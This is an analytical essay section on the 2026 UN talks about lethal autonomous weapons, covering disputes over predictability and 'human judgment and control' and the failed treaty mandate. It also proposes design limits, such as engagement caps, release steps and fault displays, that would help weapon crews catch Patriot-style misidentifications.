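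When governments discussed this draft in early 2026, some participants complained that it omitted earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The chair put similar language into the June and July drafts, but the group removed it in the final session. The report adopted on September 4 no longer required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. The group had also removed the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and the limit on the number of engagements.

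The final text also changed the drafts' phrase "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Critics feared that the new order would allow a machine to exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

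Pakistan had earlier explained the two halves of the phrase in a way that resembles the time inequality. Judgment covers questions such as whether a target is lawful, and control is the practical ability to act on the answer by starting, changing or stopping an attack. An operator can have either without the other. A crew that recognizes a friendly aircraft two seconds before impact has made a judgment but can no longer act on it. If a crew has a working abort button but doesn't know that the track is wrong, it has control without the information it needs to judge.

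The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator's intervention. The chair explained that a weapon can still fit this description if it picks individual targets within a named category. Patriot therefore seems to fit, since a crew in automatic mode approves a category such as ballistic missiles and the computer chooses the tracks. Because the description is based on capability, Patriot would presumably fit even while the crew is using semi-automatic mode.

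The legal scholar Aurel Sari noted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description could also cover loose networks of sensors, computers and weapons, in which the sensor that finds the target and the computer that confirms it may change from moment to moment. This would give operators another hidden state to track. Gettysburg's crew had trouble knowing which of their sources of information were working even though those sources were fixed.

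Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations despite its gaps. By the middle of the treaty's review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

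The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal through the last night. They replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold favors a treaty and blames Russia and the United States. The ICRC (2026) also regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons, but the talks have produced no binding rule about how predictable the weapons must be or how much time an operator must have.

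### How predictable is predictable enough?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers predictability necessary for obeying the law, because a commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack will spare civilians. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep the ban on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate, the requirement for adequate predictability, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. These objects remain military, whereas a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be a lawful target at one moment and an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

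Several governments objected to the language on predictability. Hankyoreh 21 reported that Russia, India and Israel called terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" unclear. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, not the ability to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan replied that it wanted systems to be predictable, not absolutely predictable.

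Türkiye is right, but few had made the demand it objected to. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session, Australia and Singapore wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the word, and the United Kingdom wanted a weapon's behavior to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with such technology, supported keeping predictability and reliability and said any responsible user would want both.

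Israel's argument is stronger, because no weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells regularly land away from their targets. But an artillery officer knows roughly how far shells scatter at a given range, and can aim at least that far from a hospital. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a learned classifier in untested conditions. A reasonable assessment before an attack therefore requires some evidence of how the weapon behaves in similar conditions, which is close to what was asked for in the deleted paragraph.

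The Red Cross proposals would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. Patriot wrongly classified the track as an anti-radiation missile in the first case and as a ballistic missile in the second, and missiles are military objects by nature. A rule about target types restricts what the crew permits the weapon to attack, but the weapon applies the rule using its own classifier, so it can still hit the wrong target if the classifier is wrong.

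### Designs for a slow or mistaken crew

Limits on place, time and number avoid this problem because a weapon can enforce them without recognizing anything. A clock and a position sensor are enough to stop it from firing after midnight or outside a marked area. A cap on engagements is even simpler to enforce, and a battery that must get new permission after two launches can hit at most two friendly aircraft before a person intervenes, however bad its classifier is. For that reason, it is more regrettable that the UN text lost the cap than that it lost some of the vaguer terms. In a salvo, a cap could leave the battery waiting for permission while missiles are still arriving, so commanders would need to set it according to the threat.

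The evidence for such limits is mainly logical. If the position sensor works, it follows from the design that a weapon will not fire outside its area, and engineers can check this with the methods Rushby used on the MD-88. They can't use those methods to show that the area will contain no friendly aircraft. Someone has to keep it clear, and crews have to know where its edges are.

Requiring a separate step to release fire, as Patriot's Weapon Safe setting does, follows similar logic. If the crew is slow or confused, the system does not fire. Armed Forces Journal described Weapon Safe as a step back from fully automatic engagement, which fairly describes both its benefit and its drawback.

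But a release step stops a wrong shot only if the person thinks before using it. In the Amsterdam to London flights, pilots called out most new modes before looking at them, and a crew that has approved hundreds of correct recommendations in training may likewise start to approve them before checking. On Gettysburg, the captain decided to fire and still chose the wrong target. The step protects well against accidental firing but much less against a mistaken belief about the target.

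The foot-pedal experiment with text editing and the accidents at Strasbourg and on the John S. McCain support giving weapons only a few firing states and making those states hard to confuse. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with weapon crews. Clearer wording hardly needs a trial to justify it, since an order as ambiguous as "bring your launchers to ready" should not be able to launch a missile. The case for removing states is less certain, because crews may need different settings for missiles and aircraft.

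Showing faults clearly would have helped most on Gettysburg. Because the IFF fault came and went, a simple on/off light would not have been enough. The display could show how long ago the last reply arrived, or the system could regularly query an aircraft the crew already knows is friendly and warn them if it doesn't answer. Redesigned cockpit displays have shown promising but limited results, so it would be unwise to assume that a weapon crew will notice a new warning just because it is on the screen.

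A learned classifier can be wrong even when no part of it is broken, and a warning for unusual inputs is hard to tune. If the warning stops the weapon until the crew consents, a false alarm may let a missile through. If it only lights a lamp, the crew has to notice the lamp, understand it and act within the same *T*.

Navies and armies could compare these designs in simulated attacks that include a few wrong labels and hidden faults. They could vary the display and the release step, and record how many wrong shots the crews stop and how many real missiles they let through. Measuring *N*, *D* and *A* separately would also show whether a crew that fails needs a better alarm, a better explanation or a faster switch.
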